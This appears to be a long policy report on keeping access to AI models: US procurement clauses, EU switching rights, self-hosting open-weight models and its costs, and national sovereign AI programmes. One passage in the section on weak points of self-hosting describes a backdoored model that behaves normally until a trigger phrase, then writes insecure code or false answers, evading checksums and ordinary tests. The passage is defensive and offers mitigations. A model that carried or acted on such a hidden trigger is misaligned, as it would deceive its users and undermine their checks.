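Governments can try to impose terms that private buyers can't get. The draft clause that GSA published on March 6, 2026 gave the government an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" while the contract lasted. It barred the system from refusing requests because of the seller's or the provider's discretionary policies, and it overrode any conflicting commercial terms.

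These were essentially the terms that Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon a few weeks earlier. Baker Botts, a law firm, noted that companies selling through GSA's standing contracts would have 60 days to accept the terms or lose access to those contracts. It gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would be responsible for the conduct of the AI provider behind its tool, even though it can't negotiate the standard agreement under which it uses the provider's model.

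The licence would have protected agencies from a provider withdrawing a model because it disapproved of their work. But agencies could still have lost a particular model, since the same draft allowed sellers to replace models and the licence ended with the contract. The licence could also have reduced the supply of models to government. Baker Botts warned that AI companies with little federal revenue might stop selling through GSA, leaving the government with less capable vendors.

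After industry objected, GSA published a much narrower draft on June 17. The licence is still irrevocable, but it is now "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract and to the model's commercially available features, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*. An agency that bought a model to summarise documents could therefore no longer rely on the licence to use the model for surveillance. Venable's list of the rights included in the licence also no longer mentions a ban on refusals.

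| | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Any lawful government purpose | The purposes and scope of the contract |
| Systems covered | AI systems generally | Language models that process government data, with exceptions for common products and incidental use |
| Foreign technology | Banned | Contractors must use US-controlled models as far as possible; some foreign components allowed |
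| Seller breaks the political-neutrality rules | Liable for shutdown costs if the agency ends the contract | Liable only after written notice and a failure to fix the problem; liability capped |

The clause still appears to be a draft. Comments closed on August 3. That day, PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but called some duties on developers of open-weight models unworkable. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) leaves open whether the agency will next use formal rulemaking or a quicker procedure called a deviation. Once GSA adopts a final version, contractors will have 60 days to accept it, according to Ramsden and Loring (2026).

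### The EU Data Act's right to switch

European customers have some exit rights regardless of their contract. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, lets customers of "data processing services" switch to another provider or to their own equipment. The contract can require at most two months' notice. The old provider then normally has up to 30 days to help with the move and must continue the service during that time. After that, the customer has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data. If a 30-day move is not technically feasible, the provider can take up to seven months but must justify the delay.

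From January 12, 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching, including for transferring data out. The ban doesn't cover penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, so a customer with a large spending commitment may still have to pay to leave.

The Act probably covers most hosted models, although its definition doesn't mention them. It applies to services that give customers on-demand network access to a shared, scalable pool of computing resources. A hosted model fits most of this definition because customers reach it over the internet, share the provider's machines, and use more or less capacity as they need it. The Act is also meant to cover online software, much of which customers use without configuring a computer. This weakens a provider's possible objection that its customers only buy answers. Providers have lighter duties for services built mainly for one customer, so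 users of a heavily customised model may have weaker rights.

When a provider retires a model or ends a contract, the Act lets the customer demand help with moving its data, but nothing in the switching rules clearly obliges the provider to keep running the model. The data includes the customer's inputs and outputs but excludes the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property, which probably rules out the weights of a fine-tuned model. Only providers of basic computing infrastructure have to help customers reach comparable results on the new service, so the insurer's former provider breaks no rule if the substitute writes worse letters.

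The Cursor case shows that the Act does little for customers further down the supply chain. OpenAI's customer was Cursor, an American company. A developer in Berlin could use the Act to leave Cursor, but not to make OpenAI keep supplying Cursor.

### A sample set of clauses

A small customer will get only some of the clauses below. The shared mailbox, the data export and the end of charges are the most realistic requests, because they cost the provider little. All the clauses are subject to an exception that lets the provider stop a dangerous model at once.

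| Clause, in plain words | Retirement | Changed terms | Provider suspends or ends the account | Government order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seller will not retire the named version before an agreed date, and will send six months' notice to a shared mailbox. | Helps | No | No | No |
| The old model and its successor will both run for at least 60 days. | Helps | No | No | No |
| New prices and data rules apply only from the next renewal, unless the law requires them sooner. | No | Helps | No | No |
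| The seller will suspend only the user or key at fault, and review the decision within two working days. | No | No | Helps | No |
| The seller may end the contract early only for a serious breach that the customer has not fixed within 30 days. | No | Partly | Helps | No |
| If the customer is sold, the contract continues for at least 180 days, including new models. | No | No | Helps | No |
| After the contract ends, the service continues at the same price for 90 days, if that is lawful. | No | Partly | Helps | No |
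| The customer may download its prompts, logs, settings and training examples until 60 days after the end. | Helps | Helps | Helps | Partly |
| Charges and spending commitments stop when the service does, and the seller refunds unused credit. | Helps | Partly | Helps | Helps |
| Under an order, the seller will suspend no more than it must and offer its other models at the same price. | No | No | No | Partly |

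The Munich insurer would gain most from the 60-day overlap. Its three-week approval process would leave more than a month for repairs, and it could run both models on the same claims. If a government order cut off access, these clauses would save the insurer money but not time. Its backlog becomes unacceptable after ten days, so it would still need a substitute it had already tested.

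## Running open-weight models on hardware you control

No contract can keep a hosted model running once a government forbids the provider to serve it, but an open-weight model can run without its developer. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in early November 2026. An organisation that downloads such a model takes on the work a provider normally does, and may still depend on whoever supplies the machines.

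### Who can still cut off an open-weight model

An organisation can run an open-weight model on machines it owns or rents. If it instead buys access from a company that runs the model on its own servers, it is using a hosted model like any other.

| What happens | Owned machines | Rented machines | Bought as a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer stops publishing the model | Keeps running | Keeps running | Runs for as long as the host offers it |
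| The supplier closes the account | No such supplier | Stops until the organisation rents elsewhere | Stops until the organisation finds another host |
| A government orders the supplier to cut off foreigners | Keeps running | May stop | May stop |
| The organisation's own government bans the model | Would run, but unlawfully | Would run, but unlawfully | The host would probably withdraw it |
| Processors fail | The organisation replaces them | The cloud company replaces them | The host replaces them |

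Hosts retire open-weight models too. Moonshot planned to close its hosted K2 models to new users on October 31, 2026, and retire them by the end of December, according to TrustList's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Because the weights are open, customers can often find the same model elsewhere. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, seven companies were already offering it through the gateway OpenRouter, as Willison (2026) noted.

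Those hosts still depend partly on Moonshot. K3's licence requires a company that sells access to models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot if its corporate group's revenue exceeds $20 million a year. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, points out that almost every cloud company that resells models passes this threshold. Moonshot could therefore restrict the hosted versions of K3 by refusing such agreements, although it could not stop people from running private copies.

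A customer that runs open-weight models on rented machines still depends on the cloud provider. Much of Europe's advanced AI work runs on American clouds, according to The Next Web's *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France*, and American cloud companies have to obey US government orders. A customer that keeps its own copy of the weights can move to a European cloud, but may pay up to 40% more there, according to a Capgemini executive quoted by Euronext.

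### How far behind the open models are

The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best public hosted model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them using an index from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached when Anthropic launched it 177 days earlier. A company that lost Fable 5 in June could download a model with a similar score in December, long after the suspension had ended.

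Other measures put the gap at four to ten months. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and the questions can end up in its training data, so private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will do on a company's own work.

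An average also hides large differences between tasks. Amazon (2026) published these scores when it launched Ergo. Mistral Large 4 comes from the French company Mistral.

| Kind of work (test) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Mistral Large 4 | Claude Fable 5.2 (hosted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business automation (AutomationBench-AA) | 73.3 | 70.0 | 57.8 | 76.4 |
| Professional tasks (GDPval-AA 1.0) | 89.0 | 86.2 | 86.7 | 84.4 |
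| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 59.1 | 75.2 |
| Rebuilding whole programs (ProgramBench) | 24.1 | 23.5 | 12.7 | 63.5 |
| Scientific computing (Terminal-Bench Science) | 35.7 | 21.3 | 3.1 | 70.2 |
| Very long tasks (Amazon's private test) | 13.1 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 72.6 |

Amazon ran most of these tests and had an interest in the outcome, though the automation scores come from an independent leaderboard. The models score almost the same on the professional tasks, which may be too easy. Moonshot reports a higher ProgramBench score for Kimi, 31.5, but *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026) summarises a comparison in which the commercial model scored 65.0, more than twice as high. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude from the lower half of the table that open-weight models do much worse when a task is long and one early mistake can spoil the rest.

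Open-weight models that are weaker than the best closed ones can still handle short, repetitive work that is easy to check, such as sorting messages, extracting figures from forms or drafting a letter from a file. Control Risks, a consultancy, argues that smaller, open or locally hosted models can serve a significant share of the uses companies already have in production. But an engineering team that gives an agent a day's work at a time would notice the difference at once, and a security team that uses a model to find flaws in its own software might too. Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from K3.1 Pro's training because it planned to publish the weights, and the model's score on an internal hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81.0%.

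The relevant comparison is with the model an organisation uses now, which may be well behind the frontier. The Munich insurer uses Claude Opus 4.5, which Amazon didn't test. In Amazon's tests, though, Mistral Large 4 beat the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on business automation, by 57.8 to 45.6, and matched it on professional tasks. That makes Mistral Large 4 a reasonable candidate, and the insurer can test it on the 500 German claims it has already collected.

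### Choosing, storing and serving a model

The organisation should read the licence before it tests anything, because "open-weight" means only that the weights are available. K3's $20 million clause applies to a licensee if "any of its affiliates" sells access to models, and it requires an agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. A telecoms group with a cloud subsidiary might need Moonshot's permission to use K3 in its own call centres, while an insurer with no such business would not. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo each have their own licence, so the organisation has to check the terms of every new version and keep a dated copy.

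The next step is to download the weights and check that the files are intact and genuine. A program calculates a checksum, a short string that changes if anything in the file changes, and staff compare it with the one the developer published. They should keep copies of the weights in at least two places, including one outside the cloud where the model normally runs.

The organisation also has to store the software that runs the model, such as vLLM, a widely used open-source program. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 needed so many unfinished components at launch that it worked only in ready-made packages called Docker images. An organisation that saved the weights but not the package might be unable to start the model a year later.

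vLLM accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so a gateway can treat the self-hosted model as another provider. The organisation can also fine-tune the model and keep the fine-tuned version.

The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro are in a format that holds only numbers, but following the instructions on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page means letting the computer run additional code that comes with the model. Before the model handles real data, staff should review that code, keep to the version they reviewed, block the server from connecting to the internet and give each application its own key. A hosted provider's safety classifiers don't come with the weights, so an organisation that offers the model to the public has to add its own filters.

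Organisations can test an open-weight model as they would any other substitute, but they often run a compressed copy of the weights to save memory, and this copy may answer differently from the version the developer tested. The insurer should therefore run its 500 cases on the compressed copy, using the processors and settings it would use in an emergency.

Someone has to be able to restart the model at night and when the usual engineer is on holiday, so at least two people need training. An organisation that relies on a self-hosted model every day also needs a second machine or a hosted model to fall back on if the first machine fails.

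### Sizing the hardware

The model has to fit in the memory of the processors, usually graphics processors (GPUs) made by Nvidia. Each parameter takes up a certain number of bits, and eight bits make a byte. For a model with one trillion parameters stored at four bits each:

1,000,000,000,000 × 4 ÷ 8 = 500 billion bytes, or 500 GB

Real files are somewhat larger than the formula's estimate because developers store some parts at higher precision. Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, takes up 626 GB at four bits, according to TrustList's *Ergo* (2026), compared with an estimate of 550 GB. The cloud company Hyperstack measured Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, at 1,561 GB, compared with an estimate of 1,400 GB.

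The processors also need working memory for the text of each request. Spheron, another cloud company, estimates that Kimi K2.6, a one-trillion-parameter model, takes up about 630 GB at four bits and needs another 20 GB for a single request of 256,000 tokens. Four of Nvidia's B200 processors have 768 GB in total, enough for the model and about six such requests at once, while eight have room for about 45.

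Estimates of the hardware needed to run the larger Kimi K3 vary widely because they are based on different numbers of users. Hyperstack gives eight B300 processors as the minimum. Runpod, which rents out processors, considers that enough for testing and for a few internal users. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* guide uses 32 H200s, which are older and have less memory, for one copy of the model. Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more processors. Outlook Business reported that analysts expected few users to run K3 themselves because of the cost.

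### Whether self-hosting saves money

Suppose an organisation rents eight processors at $3 an hour each and runs them all year:

8 × $3 × 8,760 hours = about $210,000

If a hosted model costs $2 per million tokens, the same money buys 105 billion tokens. Self-hosting is cheaper only if the organisation uses more than that, which means an average of over 3,330 tokens per second, day and night.

Current prices are less favourable. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) puts the median rental price for the newest group of processors at $5.45 an hour in November 2026. That group includes cheap consumer cards, so a B300 is likely to cost more. Hyperstack charged $8 even on "spot" terms, under which a cloud company can usually take the machine back at short notice. Meanwhile, hosted open-weight models have become cheap. Amazon sells Ergo at $1 per million tokens read and $3 per million written,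 while Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 and $10, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. With two tokens read for each one written, Ergo averages $1.67 per million tokens and Kimi K3.1 Pro $4.67.

| Eight processors, running all year | Yearly rental | Hosted price per million tokens | Break-even, tokens a year | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed prices | $210,000 | $2.00 | 105 billion | 3,330 |
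| Ergo, at the $5.45 median | $382,000 | $1.67 | 229 billion | 7,270 |
| Ergo, on B300s at $8 | $561,000 | $1.67 | 336 billion | 10,700 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, on B300s at $8 | $561,000 | $4.67 | 120 billion | 3,810 |

The hardware may not be able to process that much. vLLM (2026) measured 2,816 tokens a second per processor for DeepSeek-V3.2, another Chinese open-weight model, on GB300s, which are similar to the B300. The test used the same two-to-one mix and 512 simultaneous requests. At that rate, eight processors would handle about 22,500 tokens a second. Ergo uses about 50% more parameters per token than DeepSeek-V3.2, so 15,000 tokens a second is a fair guess for Ergo. Older processors would be much slower, since a GB300 processes prompts eight times as fast as an H200.

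At 15,000 tokens a second, Ergo on B300s would break even if the processors were busy about 70% of the time, nights and weekends included. Few companies have such steady demand. If all the work arrived during 2,000 office hours a year, eight processors could handle at most about 108 billion tokens, less than half the number needed to break even at the lower rental price. Kimi K3.1 Pro looks better in the table, but eight B300s might not reach 3,810 tokens a second with it, because holding the model leaves little memory for simultaneous requests.

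These sums leave out staff. Two engineers at an assumed $150,000 each would raise Ergo's break-even point at the median rental price from 229 billion tokens to 409 billion. The hosted price can also be lower, because Amazon charges $0.03 per million tokens for input it has recently processed, which makes up much of what an agent reads. Buying the processors or renting them for several years would lower the cost of self-hosting. Even so, self-hosting is unlikely to save money for an organisation with ordinary office demand, though it can still serve as insurance or keep data in-house.

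The insurer is a long way from breaking even. If it sends 5,000 letters a day, and each takes 6,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write, it uses 35 million tokens a day. Hosted Ergo would cost it $45 a day, or about $11,000 a year.

### Keeping the standby running or on disk

The insurer can own a copy of a model without paying for processors all year. It must generate about 1,200 tokens a second to write its letters during an eight-hour day, and two GB300 processors ran DeepSeek-V3.2 at 5,632 tokens a second. If a model of that size passes the insurer's tests, the insurer can either keep it running on two processors or store it on disk and rent the processors when needed. The table assumes $8 an hour for each processor.

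| | Kept running | Kept on disk |
|---|---|---|
| Rental in a normal year | $140,000 | $1,500 for four test days |
| Extra rental in an 18-day suspension | None | $6,900 |
| Time to take over | Seconds or minutes | Hours, if processors are available |
| Main danger | Staff stop testing it because it seems to work | There are no processors to rent |

For work that can wait a few days, storing a copy of the model on disk is usually a better value than keeping one running. In the earlier estimate, a workflow worth $40,000 a day had a 5% yearly chance of an 18-day suspension, and a standby that took over after one day saved $34,000 a year. A copy on disk that takes three days to start would save $30,000. Keeping the model running costs nearly $140,000 more and saves only $4,000 more. The operator of an emergency line or a payment system can't wait three days, so they have to pay for the running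 copy.

Copying Ergo's 626 GB at ten gigabits a second takes less than ten minutes of those three days. Finding the processors could take much longer, since an order that stopped a popular model would send many companies looking for them in the same week. Processors have been scarce even without such an order. The rental price of a B200 rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks in spring 2026, according to Tunguz (2026), and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting a cluster to "trying to buy drugs". The insurer could easily afford to pay double for 18 days, so the greater risk is that no machine is available.

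An organisation with enough other work for AI processors can avoid most of this risk. It can use machines it owns or has reserved for jobs that can wait, such as indexing old documents overnight, and load the standby model onto them in an emergency.

### What European companies told Reuters

Large European companies were already using several models when Fable 5 went offline. Executives from Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French data company ChapsVision spoke to Reuters at the VivaTech conference in Paris the following week. Marchandon's *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk* reports that all four companies use a mix of American, Chinese and European models to avoid depending on one provider.

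Siemens uses the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen, and Nvidia's Nemotron, alongside other American and European models. Cedrik Neike, who runs its Digital Industries business, argued that sovereignty "often gets confused with autarky" and that Siemens needs flexibility. Renault works with Google, Microsoft, Mistral, DeepSeek and the French software company Dataiku, but was not yet using DeepSeek "in a meaningful way".

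Orange, the French telecoms company, came closest to describing self-hosting as a hedge. It told Reuters that its infrastructure could run every open model, including the Chinese ones. It compared this to buying a painting in China and bringing it home, because a model on Orange's own machines sends no data abroad. It also expected executives to be "obsessed with cost per token" by the end of the year, and cited Uber, which had used up its 2026 token budget in four months.

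These statements show that the companies have alternatives, but they are weak evidence that any company could switch, because one that uses different models for different jobs may have no substitute for any of them. None of the companies told Reuters how long a switch would take or whether it had tried one, and Siemens and Renault did not say which models they run themselves.

### Weak points of self-hosting

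A downloaded model doesn't improve, so if Moonshot stopped publishing weights, its users would keep what they had but fall behind users of hosted models. Octave Klaba, the head of the French cloud company OVHcloud, told Reuters that American developers had already turned away from open models, that the European ones were "not impressive" and that only Chinese ones were left. Amazon's Ergo, released since then in December, is a strong American option, about three months behind Kimi by Raschka's measure. Companies that use open models therefore do depend on Chinese developers, but one that lost its source of new versions would have months to find another, whereas Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 in an evening.

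A legal ban could take effect faster, because a government can forbid companies to use weights they have already downloaded. A bank or a government contractor would have to comply even though the model still worked. The US government's draft purchasing clause already calls for contractors to use American-controlled models as far as possible, and Control Risks expects that export rules may come to cover fine-tuned models as well as the original weights. One precaution is to store and test two models from different countries, such as China and France. The second model requires little more than disk space and a few days of testing a year.

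Orange's comparison with a painting addresses the risk of data leaving the building, but not the risk of the model itself behaving harmfully. Someone could train a model to behave normally until it meets a particular phrase, and then to write insecure code or give a false answer. A checksum can't detect this because it only confirms that the file is the one the developer published. Ordinary tests would probably miss it too, since the testers don't know the phrase. Hosted models can have the same flaw, but their developers can correct it for every customer at once. An organisation running its own copy can limit the harm by giving the model few permissions and having a person or another program check its output before it is used for anything important. A self-hosted model is therefore safer for drafting letters than for administering servers.

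Self-hosting also makes the organisation responsible for security updates, and the time available to install them is shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2026 report in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. The serving software for a new model is hard to update quickly because a change to one unfinished component can stop the model from loading. Staff can test updates on a second copy of the system, and keep the main one off the public internet to make a delay of a few days less dangerous. A standby on disk needs the same updates before it goes live, which is another reason to start it every quarter.

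Even an organisation that owns its machines eventually needs replacement processors, and most come from Nvidia or other American companies. A US export restriction could prevent the insurer from adding capacity or replacing failed processors in a Munich data centre, though those already there would keep working. Switching to another make of processor may be hard, since a model often runs best on the type its developer designed it for. Amazon optimised Ergo for its own chips, and according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), it was unclear how easily other companies could run it at first.

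## Building national and regional AI capacity

A company that runs its own models still has to buy processors, and it can do little if a foreign government blocks the sale. Its own government may be able to do more. Sovereign AI programmes are government efforts to secure models, computing power or cloud services that a foreign state or company cannot cut off. Most secure only part of the supply. For example, a country can spend billions on data centres that run American models on American chips.

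### What a government has to secure

An AI service depends on at least six layers of supply, and a foreign cutoff has a different effect at each.

| Layer | The government's choices | Who could still cut supply | Effect of a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Buy Nvidia's, buy another make, or fund a domestic designer | The US government for American chips; foreign factories and memory makers for domestic designs | Installed chips keep working, but expansion and repairs stop |
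| Data centres | Admit foreign owners, or reserve sites and power for domestic ones | A foreign owner or its government | The owner's computers may stop at once |
| Cloud operation | An American cloud, a local company running American software, or a domestic cloud | Whoever controls the accounts, software and updates | Accounts can close within hours; missing updates cause trouble over months |
| Model weights | A hosted model, a downloaded one or a nationally trained one | The provider and its government for a hosted model; nobody abroad for a stored copy | A hosted model stops; a stored copy ages |
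| Applications | Foreign or domestic software | The vendor, and the provider of any hosted model inside the software | The tool stops or loses its AI features |
| Staff | The vendor's engineers or trained local ones | The vendor, its government, or an employer abroad that pays more | Faults take longer to fix |

Chips are the hardest layer to replace. Europe makes some of the equipment that chip factories need. The Innovator's *Key Takeaways From VivaTech 2026* (2026), citing a report by the think tank The Future Society, lists the Dutch company ASML, which dominates the market for machines that print circuits, and Austria's EV Group, which has 56% of the market for machines that bond silicon wafers. Europe could withhold this equipment in a dispute, but these companies don't make AI chips.

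China isn't an alternative supplier of AI chips for now. Huawei has shelved its plan to sell them worldwide because Chinese customers already want more than it can make, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. In June 2026 the French cloud company Scaleway agreed to install the first servers from VSORA, a Paris company that designs chips for running AI models. VSORA has no factory of its own, so France would still depend on whoever manufactures the chips.

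Domestic data centres give a country only limited protection against losing access to foreign AI models. The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, published *Dependence Day?* (2026) after the suspension of Claude Fable 5. The note concedes that having the computers on French soil might give France some leverage in negotiations with Washington, but concludes that this "would not suffice to prevent" a cutoff of American services, since a US order binds the provider wherever its computers are. It warns that new French data centres won't help European developers if American companies rent most of the computing power.

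Individuals can lose access too. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has been under US sanctions since 2025 and can no longer use American digital services, according to the Council. The same could happen to officials whose government keeps its data at home but relies on American software for email and documents.

### A test for sovereign AI programmes

Governments often call a programme "sovereign" without saying what it protects against. The claim is easier to check if they specify which specific cutoff the programme would survive, for how long, and with how much loss of capability.

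A ministry that runs an open-weight model on 1,000 Nvidia processors in a domestically owned and operated data centre could keep using it even if the United States ordered American providers to stop serving the country. The ministry would lose access to those providers' hosted models, which are slightly better than open-weight models at drafting letters and much better at long software projects.

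A US ban on selling processors to the country would have a slower effect. If 5% of the processors fail each year and the ministry can't replace them, the number left after four years is:

1,000 × 0.95⁴ = 815

If the ministry needed all 1,000 processors at the start and its demand grew by 30% a year, it would need 2,856 after four years. The original processors still working by then could do less than 30% of the work. Buying about 200 spares in advance would keep 1,000 running for the four years, but wouldn't cover the growth in demand.

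If a foreign company stopped supplying security updates for the software that manages the machines, the ministry might be able to keep using it as usual only until someone discovered a serious flaw. The ministry could then keep the system off the internet, which would be inconvenient, or replace the software in a hurry.

The ministry can check some of these answers by blocking all connections to foreign suppliers for a weekend and seeing what stops. A system whose processors, model and data are all in the country might still fail if it relies on a login service or licence check abroad.

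### Four strategies and what they cost

**Training a national model** gives a country weights that no foreign developer can withdraw, and the knowledge to train more models. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, in September 2025, along with its training data and methods. The programme behind it began with 20 million Swiss francs for 2025 to 2028 and more than 10 million processor hours on a public supercomputer. Renting that computing time would have cost about $30 million, assuming a price of $3 per processor hour.

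Apertus performed nearly as well as the best models whose developers publish everything, including the training data, but those models are much weaker than the leading commercial ones. Amazon's open-weight Ergo has about 15 times as many parameters as Apertus. Users could keep running Apertus under any order against American AI providers, but it would be considerably less capable than the models it replaced. The supercomputer used to train Apertus has Nvidia processors, so a ban on chip sales would eventually limit its successors.

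**Backing a domestic company** costs the state less if other customers help pay for development. Since 2023, a French initiative has encouraged large companies to buy from French technology firms. The Innovator quotes the French AI minister, Anne Le Hénanff, as saying it has led to more than €2 billion in contracts. That figure counts sales of all kinds of technology, so it doesn't show how much more independent the buyers became. A domestic company can also fail, be sold to a foreign owner or build its product on a foreign model.

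**Adapting open weights** is usually the cheapest way to get a capable model in a local language. In December 2023 Singapore's government announced a programme worth 70 million Singapore dollars (about $52 million) to develop language models for Southeast Asia. The programme's researchers trained its first models, called SEA-LION, from scratch, and these were small. For later versions they took models from Meta, Google and, in November 2025, China's Alibaba, and trained them further on regional languages.

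The version based on Alibaba's Qwen scored highest among open models with up to 200 billion parameters on the programme's own test of Southeast Asian languages. Singapore was therefore getting better results by adapting other developers' models than it had by building its own from scratch. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, Singapore could keep using the weights it had, and it has already shown it can switch to a different base model.

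**Buying a disconnected foreign service** offers the strongest models of the four strategies but the least certainty about how long they would last. The provider installs its hardware, software and models in the customer's building, where they run without a connection to the provider. Google sells its Gemini models this way. In September 2025, Britain's Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million contract with Google for a sovereign cloud from the same family of products, though the contract covers far more than AI.

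A US order couldn't switch off such a system remotely, and the customer would lose nothing on the first day. But updates, new models, spare parts and visits from the provider's engineers could stop. Before signing, the customer should ask whether any licence expires without contact with the provider and whether its own staff may repair the machines, since it can't otherwise tell whether the system would last a month or five years.

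A locally operated service gives less protection against losing access if it stays connected to the American provider. A domestic company may run the data centre and employ all the staff, but it still needs the provider's software updates. If the model runs on the provider's servers elsewhere, the local operator can't prevent a cutoff.

| Strategy | Example and budget | If the US stops American AI services | Main loss of capability |
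|---|---|---|---|
| National model | Switzerland: 20 million francs plus public computing time | Keeps running | Large, and growing unless the state keeps training |
| Domestic company | France: over €2 billion in contracts for all technology | Depends on which models and clouds the company uses | Varies by product |
| Adapted open weights | Singapore: 70 million Singapore dollars | Keeps running | Small for short tasks, large for long ones |
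| Disconnected foreign service | Britain: £400 million for a defence cloud | Keeps running for an uncertain time | None at first, then growing as updates stop |

These budgets show that a small state can afford to keep a usable model. A government needs large sums when it wants to compete with the strongest models or supply a whole economy with computing power. Because the budgets buy very different things, they don't show which strategy is the best value for money.

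### France replaces Palantir at one layer

France has gone further than most European countries in replacing American suppliers. In June 2026 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that the DGSI, the domestic intelligence service, would replace data-analysis tools from the American company Palantir with those of ChapsVision, a French competitor. He argued that France "cannot rely on tools developed by foreign powers". Germany's domestic intelligence service has reportedly chosen ChapsVision too.

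The move will probably take several years, according to press reports that The Innovator cites, because the DGSI renewed its long-term contract with Palantir in 2025. Until then, France remains exposed to the cutoff it wants to avoid. A sudden replacement would also be risky, since analysts would have to learn a new tool while using it on live investigations.

Marchandon reports that ChapsVision uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, as well as Alibaba's Qwen. The company considers itself sovereign if it has a credible alternative ready in case a key service stops. That is a reasonable standard, but the DGSI needs to know which models its own version uses and whether ChapsVision has tested the alternative on the agency's work. If the French software relied on a hosted American model for an important function, the DGSI would still depend on an American supplier after replacing its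 previous one.

The French AI and Digital Council wants the government to act on every layer. It calls for a preference for European suppliers in public purchasing, rules that make it easier to switch services, and up-to-date risk assessments in all organisations. It thinks Europe has done more to increase supply than to create demand. Even if the state helps a French cloud company build data centres, the company will struggle to grow if French ministries keep buying from Amazon.

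The Council sees Washington's restrictions as an opportunity for France to recruit AI developers. Many developers at American AI companies are foreign, and the order of June 2026 barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's newest models. But France can offer few of them comparable work. The Council finds very few places in the country to build or evaluate frontier models apart from Mistral and AMI Labs, a start-up co-founded by the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

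Its most expensive recommendation is for France and Europe to develop frontier models themselves. The Council considers it risky to leave that to others and concentrate on applications, because Europe lost access to Claude Mythos 5, a model for defending computer systems, just when such models were becoming important. Some people favor that approach because good models are readily available. The Council proposes reserving some computing power on publicly funded European machines, such as Alice Recoque in France and Jupiter in Germany, for frontier research.

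### The EU's technology sovereignty package

The European Commission proposed a package of measures on June 3, 2026, nine days before Fable 5 went offline. It consists of two draft laws, the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act, plus a strategy for open-source software and a plan for using digital technology in energy (European Commission, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026).

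Under the published figures, data centres would get €200 billion by 2036, and the chip industry a further €120 billion. Cloud services, AI and gigafactories, which are very large computing centres, would share €100 billion, and open-source software would get €2 billion over seven years. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) points out that most of these are mobilisation targets, meaning amounts the Commission hopes to attract, largely from private investors, rather than money it has set aside.

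The European Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and reduce dependence on foreign clouds. Three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, while EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, according to the Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The Commission warns in the proposal that decisions by foreign actors could interrupt services.

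To deal with that danger, the act would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services. National governments would assess the risks to their public services and decide which level each kind of work needs. Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a critical study for the think tank Open Future, examined what the levels would require:

- About 70% of public-sector activities would stay at level 1, because higher levels are reserved for work that helps to preserve public order.
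- Level 2 still leaves room for "sovereign cloud" offers that involve the big American companies.
- Level 3 generally excludes foreign control, but the Commission could later exempt companies from "associated" countries.
- The assessment covers dependence on foreign software but leaves out hardware.

Warso and Irion conclude that the act is more likely to preserve the current market than to change it. Under the three-question test, a level 3 service should survive an order against American cloud companies unless the Commission has granted an exemption, but a level 2 service might not. The levels don't cover hardware, so a rating wouldn't show how long a service could run without new American chips.

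The levels also apply to cloud services, so a good rating wouldn't guarantee access to any particular AI model. If a ministry used a European cloud but sent its requests to a hosted American model, a US order could still cut off its access to the model.

The act was still a proposal on November 18, when the European Parliamentary Research Service last updated *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both approve it. The two members leading Parliament's work on the act have proposed amendments, and on November 11 Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported their push for greater European control. Their version would require public authorities to justify choosing closed software over open source, according to Cattan's *The European Parliament Takes a Step From 'AI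 First' Toward 'People First'* (2026). The Council has drafted two sets of amendments but has not published them.

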